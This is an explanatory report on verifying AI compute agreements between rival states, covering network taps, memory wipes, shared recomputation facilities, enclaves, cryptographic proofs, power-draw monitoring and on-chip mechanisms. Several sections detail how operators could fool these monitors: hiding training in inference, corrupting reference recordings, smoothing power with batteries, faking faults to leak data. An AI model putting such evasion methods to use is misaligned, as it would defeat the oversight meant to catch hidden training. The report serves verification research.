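Repeating declared work can't reveal a job that the prover left out of the declaration. The June 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues therefore describes a gateway device, a kind of network tap, on every link between a cluster and the outside world. The device fingerprints all the data that passes through it and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the prover stores the data. When the verifier later picks some of the fingerprints, the prover has to produce the matching data and show which declared job it came from.

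Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A glass splitter in the optical fiber gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can recalculate the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device holds data packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the prover can't hide messages in their timing. It also overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a message. Some of these parts need random values, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

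The device makes it harder to get the results of a secret training run out of the cluster, but it doesn't stop the run itself. If better replay tests cut the leak rate from 40 megabits a second to a hundredth of that, sending out the one-terabyte model would take more than seven months. The prover could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues put that leak at only about a thousand bits a day. These estimates assume that the taps cover every way out, so guards and sensors would have to rule out radio transmitters, signals sent through power lines and people carrying out storage drives.

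Taps suit inference better than training. An inference site can run a model on a pod of a few hundred chips, and a tap on the pod's outside link records the prompts and answers. A large training run exchanges enormous amounts of data among all the chips in a cluster, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal links. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that taps can go at either level. Internal taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. A reply in the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of the working paper posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

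If a cluster's operator promises to run only inference, limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could be simpler than recording their traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference. It notes that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that works on a single tray of chips. Decentralized training methods still make it hard to choose a safe limit.

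### Proving that memory is empty

A cluster could also keep a hidden model in spare memory and work on it between declared jobs. To rule this out, the verifier can ask for a proof of secure erasure, which shows that the machine has overwritten its memory with data the verifier chose.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how a verifier can check that a machine has erased its memory. The verifier sends a short random key, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept some of its old data would not have room for all the numbers, so it would have to recalculate the missing ones in that time. In Amodo's test of ordinary working memory, recreating a missing number took at least 65,536 steps of the calculation, but the processor could perform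 only about 40,900 in a millisecond.

Amodo estimates from tests on Nvidia H200 hardware that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The disk in Amodo's test was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full wipe. The machine has to keep a small operating system running, which leaves some memory unwiped. Amodo expects to get that amount below one gigabyte. It hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the network switches.

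The whole system must be full at the same moment, or the prover could move hidden data from one machine to another during the wipe. If a cluster could wipe all its trays in parallel, a monthly 43-minute wipe would take up 0.1% of its working time, and a monthly 24-hour wipe would take up 3.3%. Keeping disks outside the trays might avoid much of that lost time, but the verifier would then need another way to check the disks.

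### A facility that neither side controls

The facility that repeats the work must have access to the weights, data and code, so it is the most sensitive part of the scheme. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would build and guard. Cankaya would instead put a small facility inside the prover's site, so that secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

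Cankaya's version has at least three separate computer systems: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They come from different supply chains and receive the same files through optical splitters. Each system repeats the work, and the facility releases a result only if all their results match. Each party's system can send the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips without including the prover's claimed answer, so a tampered chip couldn't just return that answer. A small, simple computer then compares the answers.

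This arrangement avoids the need for electronics that rival states both trust. Researchers have spent three decades trying to build such electronics for inspecting nuclear warheads, and according to Cankaya they have failed with all but very simple chips. One reason is that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the visible layout.

Because all three systems must agree, the prover's system could block a finding by giving a different answer if a replay exposed a violation. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, but the prover could blame a technical fault. A dishonest verifier could also cause faults deliberately, since each one can carry a bit of secret information out of the facility. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate them. The working paper does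 not specify what an investigation would involve, although the value of the whole system depends on it.

The size of the verification facility is another difficulty. Cankaya imagines one as small as three server racks, which may be enough for checking inference. But if the original run used 100,000 H100s, repeating 300 of its 10,000 training segments in the same time would take 3,000. With three systems each repeating the work, the facility would need 9,000, or 9% of the cluster. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification cost below 10% of the hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%. With blocks as small as AFTUNE's, the same 300 checks would need only about 36 H100s in each system.

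### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, could replace the three systems with one. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how an enclave proves what software it is running. The enclave fingerprints each layer of software as it loads. The chip then signs a report containing the fingerprints and a random number from the user. Before sending any data, the user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip and confirms that the fingerprints match those of the software both sides approved.

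As with location checks, each side would have to trust the other's chipmakers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, so it suited small checks better than frontier training. AFTUNE avoids this limit by training on ordinary chips and using enclaves only to repeat the sampled blocks. Few AI companies offer customers even the simpler kind of proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined made Nvidia's confidential computing available through their developer interfaces.

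Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware. The prover produces a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, and the verifier can check it without learning the secret inputs. Producing the proof typically takes at least a thousand times as much computing as the original calculation, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Most zero-knowledge systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, and they use whole-number arithmetic that doesn't exactly match the arithmetic AI chips use.

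Proving only a sample of answers makes this overhead bearable for inference. Cankaya calculates that a site with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. This assumes a 13-billion-parameter model. Extrapolating from zkLLM's tests, Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as many GPUs for proofs to give the same assurance.

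Proofs of training are much further from being practical. At a thousandfold overhead, proving 300 of the 10,000 segments would take 30 times as much computing as the training run. Even proving only 300 small blocks would take about a third as much as the run. Both estimates assume that proofs of training would be as efficient as proofs of inference.

Anchuri and colleagues make verification faster by checking less of the computation. The prover commits to all the values a model calculates while producing an answer. The verifier then follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks the arithmetic at each step. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method reliably detected when a substantially different model had been substituted. It covers only inference and can't guarantee that every step was correct.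 It also reveals some of the model's internal values, so rivals would have to run it inside their shared facility or add further cryptography.

| Method | Extra computing | Tested on | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in a shared facility | 0.04% to 3% of the run for 300 checks, multiplied by the number of systems | Inference on a 4-billion-parameter model | Its own system in the facility |
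| Repetition in enclaves | 0.04% to 3% of the run for 300 checks, plus fingerprinting | Fine-tuning of several open-source models | The enclave's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A thousand times the work proved, or more | Inference on a 13-billion-parameter model | No hardware, only the mathematics and the software |
| Lightweight proofs | Milliseconds per answer | Inference on a 7-billion-parameter model | No hardware, but it must accept statistical evidence |

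Repetition in a shared facility looks like the best way for two rivals to check each other's training. It is the only method in the table that doesn't require them to trust a foreign manufacturer, use a thousand times the original compute or reveal parts of the model. But it also depends more than the others on a building, equipment and guards that don't yet exist.

### What the pilots have tested

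Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version of a system for verifying AI workloads. The prover would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check them using devices added to existing data centers and a cluster that lets very little information out. Two groups are working on parts of this system.

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo has published measurements of memory wiping, but no results yet from the combined pilot.

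Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a test bed in a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with two servers, each holding eight H100s. The test bed will test claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team, whose job is to break the system, chooses its own tests without showing them to Lucid in advance. Its planned attacks include forged enclave reports, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid has committed to publishing the results even if they are bad, but has none to report yet. The project is due to last 18 months.

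Lucid's first version doesn't test the June 2026 tap design, because it records summary data about network traffic instead of fingerprinting all of it, and relies on enclaves to identify the model. Lucid plans to develop recomputation systems that the red team can attack later, which would fill an important gap. Lucid reports that Amodo's own review of the field found that nobody had started red-team tests of recomputation, and rated the security of recomputation servers, tap installation and physical security as "not on track".

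### From one rack to 100,000 chips

Lucid describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as an unsolved problem. It predicts that the hardest parts will be handling so many devices and proving that workers have installed each one correctly.

| Task | What exists | What a 100,000-chip training cluster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating work exactly | Inference on a small model | Training steps that span the whole cluster |
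| Recording traffic | A rack-level pilot without published results | Taps on every outside link, and probably samples from internal links |
| Wiping memory | Measurements on H200 hardware | A simultaneous wipe of every chip, disk and switch |
| Shared facility | Designs | Three independent systems with between 36 and 3,000 H100s each |
| Resisting attack | A test bed with 16 GPUs | Tests by people with the skills and budget of a state |

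Some parts of the device should scale well. Cankaya and colleagues note that stock exchanges and military networks already use similar taps, and other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. But the team's software simulation ran at only 39 megabits a second, and nobody has built the complete device. The team expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few engineers' salaries for a few months.

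Hardware failures become a much bigger problem as clusters grow. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 interruptions a day, or about 7,000 during a run the size of Grok 4's. After an interruption, developers normally go back to the last saved snapshot and lose the work done since then. The prover's declaration would have to include this lost work, or honest restarts would look like missing chip-hours. The facility would also have to repeat some of the lost work, because a dishonest prover could invent restarts to cover time spent on a secret run.

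Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed before then could still require developers to save snapshots and commit to their fingerprints during training. This needs no new hardware and would let a verifier check those runs later, once a trustworthy facility existed. The states would have to agree on the format in advance, because nobody can add a missing snapshot or batch record to a run after it has finished.

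## Telling training from other work by power draw

Repeating a rival's training steps requires a shared facility that nobody has built, so a verifier will want evidence that is easier to get. One possible source is a cluster's power draw, which follows a different pattern during training than during most other work. A meter on the electricity supply might therefore reveal an undeclared training run without giving anyone access to the weights, data or code.

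### How the loads differ

In each step of a large training run, the chips all compute at once, then pause to combine their updates to the weights over the network. Their power use therefore rises and falls in unison, often about once a second. An H100's power drops about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses to communicate, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing these swings. A job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Power also drops when the run saves a snapshot of the weights. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) measured steady power during training and quick drops during each save.

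Inference has two phases. Reading a prompt ("prefill") keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while the speed of generating the answer ("decode") depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Users' requests arrive at irregular times and the software constantly regroups them, so the load follows demand and has no regular cycle.

Scientific computing has no single pattern of power draw. Some simulations run in cycles, and one with a cycle of about a second could look like training.

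Total energy is another clue. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same amount of text, and so about three times as much energy. A developer can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it.

### Where to put the meter

| Level | Instrument | What it can show | Main weakness |
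|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Built-in counters | Power, temperature, memory use, data traffic | The owner's software could fake the readings |
| Chip's supply cable | Clamp-on current probe | The phases of a training step | Needs a probe for every chip |
| Server or rack | Electricity meter | Which machines are active, and for how long | Other equipment adds to the reading |
| Building | A few fast electricity meters | The rhythm of one dominant training run | Cooling, batteries and other jobs can blur it |

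Baker and colleagues note that measuring power closer to the chips gives smaller errors but may require changes to the servers. They suggest putting the meters in tamper-evident cases and letting the owner examine a random sample of the devices. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

None of these instruments reads data directly, but very detailed measurements can still leak secrets. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites other researchers who recovered the design and weights of models from physical signals. But in the paper's own tests, keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the detection of training, so the two sides could agree on a slower meter, which would probably leak less.

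### Learning from examples of training

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then fitted software to tell training, inference and other work apart. The software was right 97% of the time on models it had not been fitted to. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, which leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory.

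Rahman and Tajdari read the built-in counters on nine types of GPU once a second. Across 1,404 runs, which included simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, their software separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. They assume that the owner can't forge the counter readings, but today's chips lack the protections needed to prevent this.

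Both teams also tried to disguise training. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. When the software had not been fitted to this disguise, the outside probe caught 48% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a check for the power dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98%. In the study of built-in counters, detection fell to 43% when the evader knew how an earlier version of the software worked.

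### The November 2026 experiment

A verifier could instead record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything that differs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed this kind of signature check, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested it on one H200 with a current probe on its auxiliary supply cable. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of a small language model with 168 million parameters.

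The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson fitted the software only to recordings of that work, then used separate recordings of decode and idling to set an alarm threshold. The software scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows, each starting a second after the last, scored above the threshold.

Kimpson disguised training, including full training and LoRA, in five ways: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the time between steps, adding idle time, and lowering the chip's power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every group.

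On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The test covered only training that alternated with inference.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and ran inference for only about half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half hour, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

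The check depends heavily on the reference recordings. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. Secret training during the recordings was more dangerous. After just 90 seconds of training was added to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor never detected the hardest disguise, and it raised no extra false alarms. Undisguised training still triggered the alarm, so testing the monitor with an ordinary training job would not have exposed the problem. The verifier therefore has to make sure the owner can't train anything during the recordings.

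References can also go out of date. One made from about four minutes of decode on a single day flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. A large cloud company would have to record many models under many conditions, and Kimpson didn't test how much that would cost. The experiment also left out LoRA mixed with inference, evaders who adapt to the detector, and training spread over several chips.

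An alarm in this system means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. A classifier fitted to examples of training can identify training specifically, but may not work well on other data. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method to the new recordings, the version hardened against disguises labeled all the declared prefill as training. The unhardened version mislabeled only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed the hardest disguise.

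### From one chip to a building

One meter for a whole building would be much more practical than 100,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their software divides a recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the load varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong rhythm that changes only slowly from one piece to the next, a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

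When one training run made up most of the load, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would be too slow for this.

These results may not carry over to real buildings. The simulation assumed that training swings repeat about 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and the software searched only slightly beyond that range. Power swings measured during H100 training can be as slow as one every tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). A verifier could also search for slower rhythms by analyzing longer stretches of the recording.

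*Mechanisms to Verify* warns that power-hungry non-AI work in the same data center could make building-wide checks ineffective, and suggests running that work elsewhere.

### When the owner shapes the load

Disguising training usually slows it down. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, and a 69% reduction would make a run take more than three times as long.

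In the building simulation, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the software still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the same penalty applied to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 56 days instead of 29. A state with plenty of chips might accept that, because nearly all of the 13% of runs not caught on the first day would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched. The disguise worked that well only when the training steps repeated at certain rates.

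Batteries are a more serious threat to the method. A battery between the chips and the meter could supply extra power during each burst of computing and recharge during each pause, so the meter would show a flat load. Smoothing is poor evidence of cheating, because honest owners also have reasons to do it. *EasyRider* reports that some proposed data centers have been turned down because training could destabilize the grid, and its own design smooths the load inside each rack. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes running inference during the pauses for saving snapshots, also to help the grid. The verifier could put a meter on the chips' side of the battery, but if smoothing is built into the racks, this would take many more meters.

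Meters are also bad at measuring the amount of hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested Nvidia A100s and found that the most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least energy-intensive one. A cheater can run the declared work with numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work. The researchers hid work equal to 41% of a chip's peak capacity this way. That is about as many operations as a chip performs in ordinary training, although these were 8-bit integer operations, which the researchers consider unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch.

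The theoretical limit on hidden work was 116% of peak capacity, because hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. Re-running the declared work, knowing the chip's clock speed and making further assumptions about the hidden work would lower the limit to 5.9%. Even then, if the same limit applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the cluster could complete a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 200 days.

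### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning run alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and updating the model's weights. Much of the run may therefore draw power like a model serving users. None of these power studies tested reinforcement learning.

The closest test is probably Rahman and Tajdari's, which mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference. They also tested a model that kept learning while it served requests. Their existing software detected only about half of these two kinds of training, but it detected 87% to 100% after they fitted it to other ways of disguising training.

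Real reinforcement learning could be harder to detect, because several minutes may pass between weight updates. A five-second recording could miss them, so the verifier would have to monitor power draw continuously. A developer can also generate the answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another. The first group would then look like an inference cluster, even if it did most of the computing for the run.

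Power readings can't show whether computing used to generate answers counts as training. If an agreement allows only inference, a detected weight update is grounds for an investigation. If it allows some reinforcement learning, the verifier also needs records of where the generated answers went, which power readings can't provide.

### What to do with an alarm

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 periods, 10 of which contain a violation, using a detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of periods without one. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alarms (10 × 0.95) and 19.8 false ones (990 × 0.02), so about a third of the alarms will be true.

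| Violations in 1,000 periods | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | 91% |

With 10 violations and a 2% false-alarm rate, the verifier has to investigate about 30 periods to find nine or ten violations. Those investigations need a different kind of evidence. Repeating the power test may not help much, since a simulation that caused one false alarm would probably cause another.

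The verifier could first request the job records and check whether a repair, a test or an undeclared simulation explains the alarm. If this cleared 15 of the 20 false alarms and none of the true ones, about two-thirds of the remaining 15 alarms would be true. A cheater could prepare a false explanation, so the verifier would have to test some explanations by re-running the jobs. Inspectors could then concentrate on the remaining cases. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

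The number of false alarms also depends on how the verifier combines its readings. If 100 buildings each had a 1% false-alarm rate for every five-minute period, they would produce 288 false alarms a day. Combining each building's readings for a whole day into one test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would reduce this to about one every ten days. Waiting a day is acceptable when a banned run takes weeks. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A verifier using probes would therefore have to respond only when many chips departed from their declared work at the same time, as they would in a large training run.

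The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence, because a corrupted reference or a well-placed battery can stop a meter from raising an alarm during training. The verifier should therefore keep re-running some randomly chosen work at every site, whatever the meters show, and use alarms to decide where to check further.

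## Building checks into chips that rival states can accept

Power meters and network taps collect evidence outside the AI chip, and owners can sometimes obscure that evidence. Chips could instead keep and sign their own records, or block forbidden jobs, using features that researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms. These could cover many more chips than inspectors can visit, but a rival state will accept them only if it believes nobody else can use them to spy on its chips or disable them.

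### Four ways a chip could report or limit its use

An attestation is a signed report of which software a chip has loaded, like those used in secure enclaves. Nvidia's H100 can already produce one using a secret key fused into the chip at the factory, and the H100 starts only if its firmware has a valid signature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia designed these protections for customers who share a cloud, and they don't protect the GPU from physical attacks. In an agreement between states, the party being checked has the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

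A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but they exist for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. A design by James Petrie would instead scatter about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance* doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for defenses against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

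A connection limit would use the chip itself to enforce the slow links between groups of chips that others have proposed for inference-only clusters. One version would keep traffic leaving each group below 1 gigabyte a second. But decentralized training can already run over internet connections, most of which are slower than that. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing.

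An operating license is a signed permission that expires. Unless it is renewed, the chip slows down or stops. A license works better than a "stop" command because the chip's owner could block the command but can't forge a renewal. In a scheme described by the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance, so 100,000 unlicensed H100s would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

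The longer a license lasts, the more computation a cluster's owner can do after breaking an agreement. With a three-month license, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could still perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. A license could instead allow a fixed number of operations, as Petrie proposes, but this needs a reliable meter.

### What is ready, and for which agreement

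*Hardware-Level Governance* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. No mechanism in the first level requires a change to the chip. The paper also discusses which mechanisms suit which kind of agreement.

| Setting | Mechanisms that suit it best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules within one country | Cloud companies' records, identity checks on customers, software that recognizes training, legal licenses for large runs, signed reports on workloads | Mostly deployable now or near-term, but signed reports on workloads need research |
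| Deal between two states | Location checks, signed reports tied to a license, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, remote disabling | Export and equipment controls exist; location checks are near-term; remote disabling needs research |
| Treaty with many members | On-chip meters, proof of training, a sealed checking processor, inspections, off switches, controls on chipmaking equipment | Inspections and equipment controls are deployable now; the rest need research |

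Companies must obey their national regulator, so it can make do with tools that a rival state could easily defeat. The mechanisms in the treaty row are the least developed because treaty members have to assume that an owner will attack its own chips. Requiring several governments to approve a training run would also be most useful in a treaty, but the paper rates this as speculative.

Remote disabling shows why technical readiness isn't enough. It suits a two-state deal because it gives the seller leverage after a sale, but the paper rates it as politically speculative because many states won't accept that leverage. The ratings are one researcher's judgment of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

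Proposals for international agreements often include these features anyway. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five have limits on connections, four have on-chip verification, four have kill switches and three have expiring licenses.

### A sealed processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a design meant for states that don't trust each other. FlexHEG puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, record it and sign statements about it.

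If sensors detect somebody opening the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This circuit has no link to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. Anyone could examine the guarantee processor's design and software, which might build on existing open-source security chips such as OpenTitan.

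Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to training a model, and the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. The guarantee processors sign a receipt for each contribution, listing its inputs and outputs so that nothing is counted twice. They then add up the contributions, which total 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and sign a final receipt showing only that the total is below the limit. The verifier learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not the exact total, the data or the design of the model.

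Receipts could also show that a site did not carry out a secret training run. The owner would use them to account for all the site's computing capacity, including idle time, and show that none of it went into a forbidden model. This would serve much of the same purpose as a shared recomputation facility without requiring anyone to repeat the training.

The guarantee processor can't detect whether a user searching software for weaknesses wants to repair them or exploit them, because the search looks the same in both cases. It also can't track weights that leave the enclosure unencrypted, so an owner could continue training them on other hardware. A developer might also train several models below the limit and combine them into one larger system, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than a single large model.

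Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG device or tested one against physical attack. It is unclear how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

### Verifying or enforcing

States could use the same hardware for two kinds of agreement. Under a verify-only agreement, the chip runs any job its owner chooses, and the owner supplies signed reports. Other governments respond to a state that breaks the rules or stops reporting. Under an enforced agreement, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden jobs, and no state can change the rules alone.

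When chips enforce the rules, a state can't suddenly abandon the agreement, at least on those chips. But if a state secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, it could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Under a verify-only agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they discovered the violation.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, use a simple model to compare the two. Neither of two rival states gains by breaking the agreement first if:

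V × (1 − r) × p < 1

If a state values winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10% risk of ending in catastrophe for both sides, the agreement holds as long as the first state to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. If the state values winning twice as much as keeping the agreement, that chance must be below 56% at the same risk of catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verify-only agreement would probably be more stable, because quick detection keeps p close to 50%. This conclusion depends on the other side being able to restart its own program quickly, and on V, for which they have only a rough guess. In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it would to a state that could accept second place.

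An agreement could combine the two approaches. In a "binding commitment", an owner locks its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and proves to others that it can't unlock them early. Two states could take turns locking a few chips at a time. Expiring licenses could also help in a mostly verify-only agreement when a state reports that chips have gone missing. If the licensing governments can show that they issued no new licenses for those chips, a rival can be more confident that the chips aren't running in a secret data center.

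### The dispute over back doors and kill switches

China has already objected to the possibility of foreign control over its chips. On July 31, 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in Nvidia's H20 chips (Fortune, 2025). A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. According to the state news agency's account in China Daily (2025), the regulator cited American experts who had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Another Chinese state outlet, CGTN (2025), mentioned Senator Cotton's location bill in its report on the summons.

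Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also rejects kill switches in principle. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company released it in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips.

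NVIDIA argues that hackers would eventually exploit any built-in switch. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged users' trust. The company accepts software for monitoring or locating devices if the user knows about and agrees to it.

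This argument is strong against secret controls and against an off switch held by one government, but much weaker against a verify-only mechanism with a public design, because it has no switch to steal. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure buyers in both countries.

Public denials may not satisfy a suspicious buyer, however. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026) contrasts Nvidia's public position with its reported private admission that it could track its chips. A company that can locate a chip can't necessarily disable it, but a foreign government that learns of the first capability in this way has reason to want evidence that the second doesn't exist.

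### What could make a mechanism acceptable

The quickest way to get a design would probably be for one government to pay for it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US could give Nvidia a defense contract to develop verification hardware, and use its emergency production powers to make the company prioritize it. China would have good reason to distrust hardware developed under a US defense contract.

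Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest an open review in which experts from both sides demand a reason for every design choice. Publishing the design isn't enough, because a subtle weakness can look like an ordinary engineering decision. Some people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. The most suspicious states may insist on designing the parts together from the start, especially the enclosure, because engineers can't prove mathematically that physical defenses work.

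If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. In an illustration by Aarne and Petrie, this raises the security overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. Someone who exploited a hidden weakness in either processor couldn't get a forbidden job approved, because the other would still reject it. But they could lock the device by deliberately making the outputs differ.

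Each side could instead build the enclosures that seal the other side's chips, since it would want them to be as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't use this method for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

Both sides would also have to confirm that factories were following the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000 and examining some of the chips under a microscope. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, by the same formula that inspectors use to look for missing chips. If 7,900 H100s had been altered, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, the chance would be more than 99.9%. But a single altered device may be enough to smuggle out a model's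 weights, and the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

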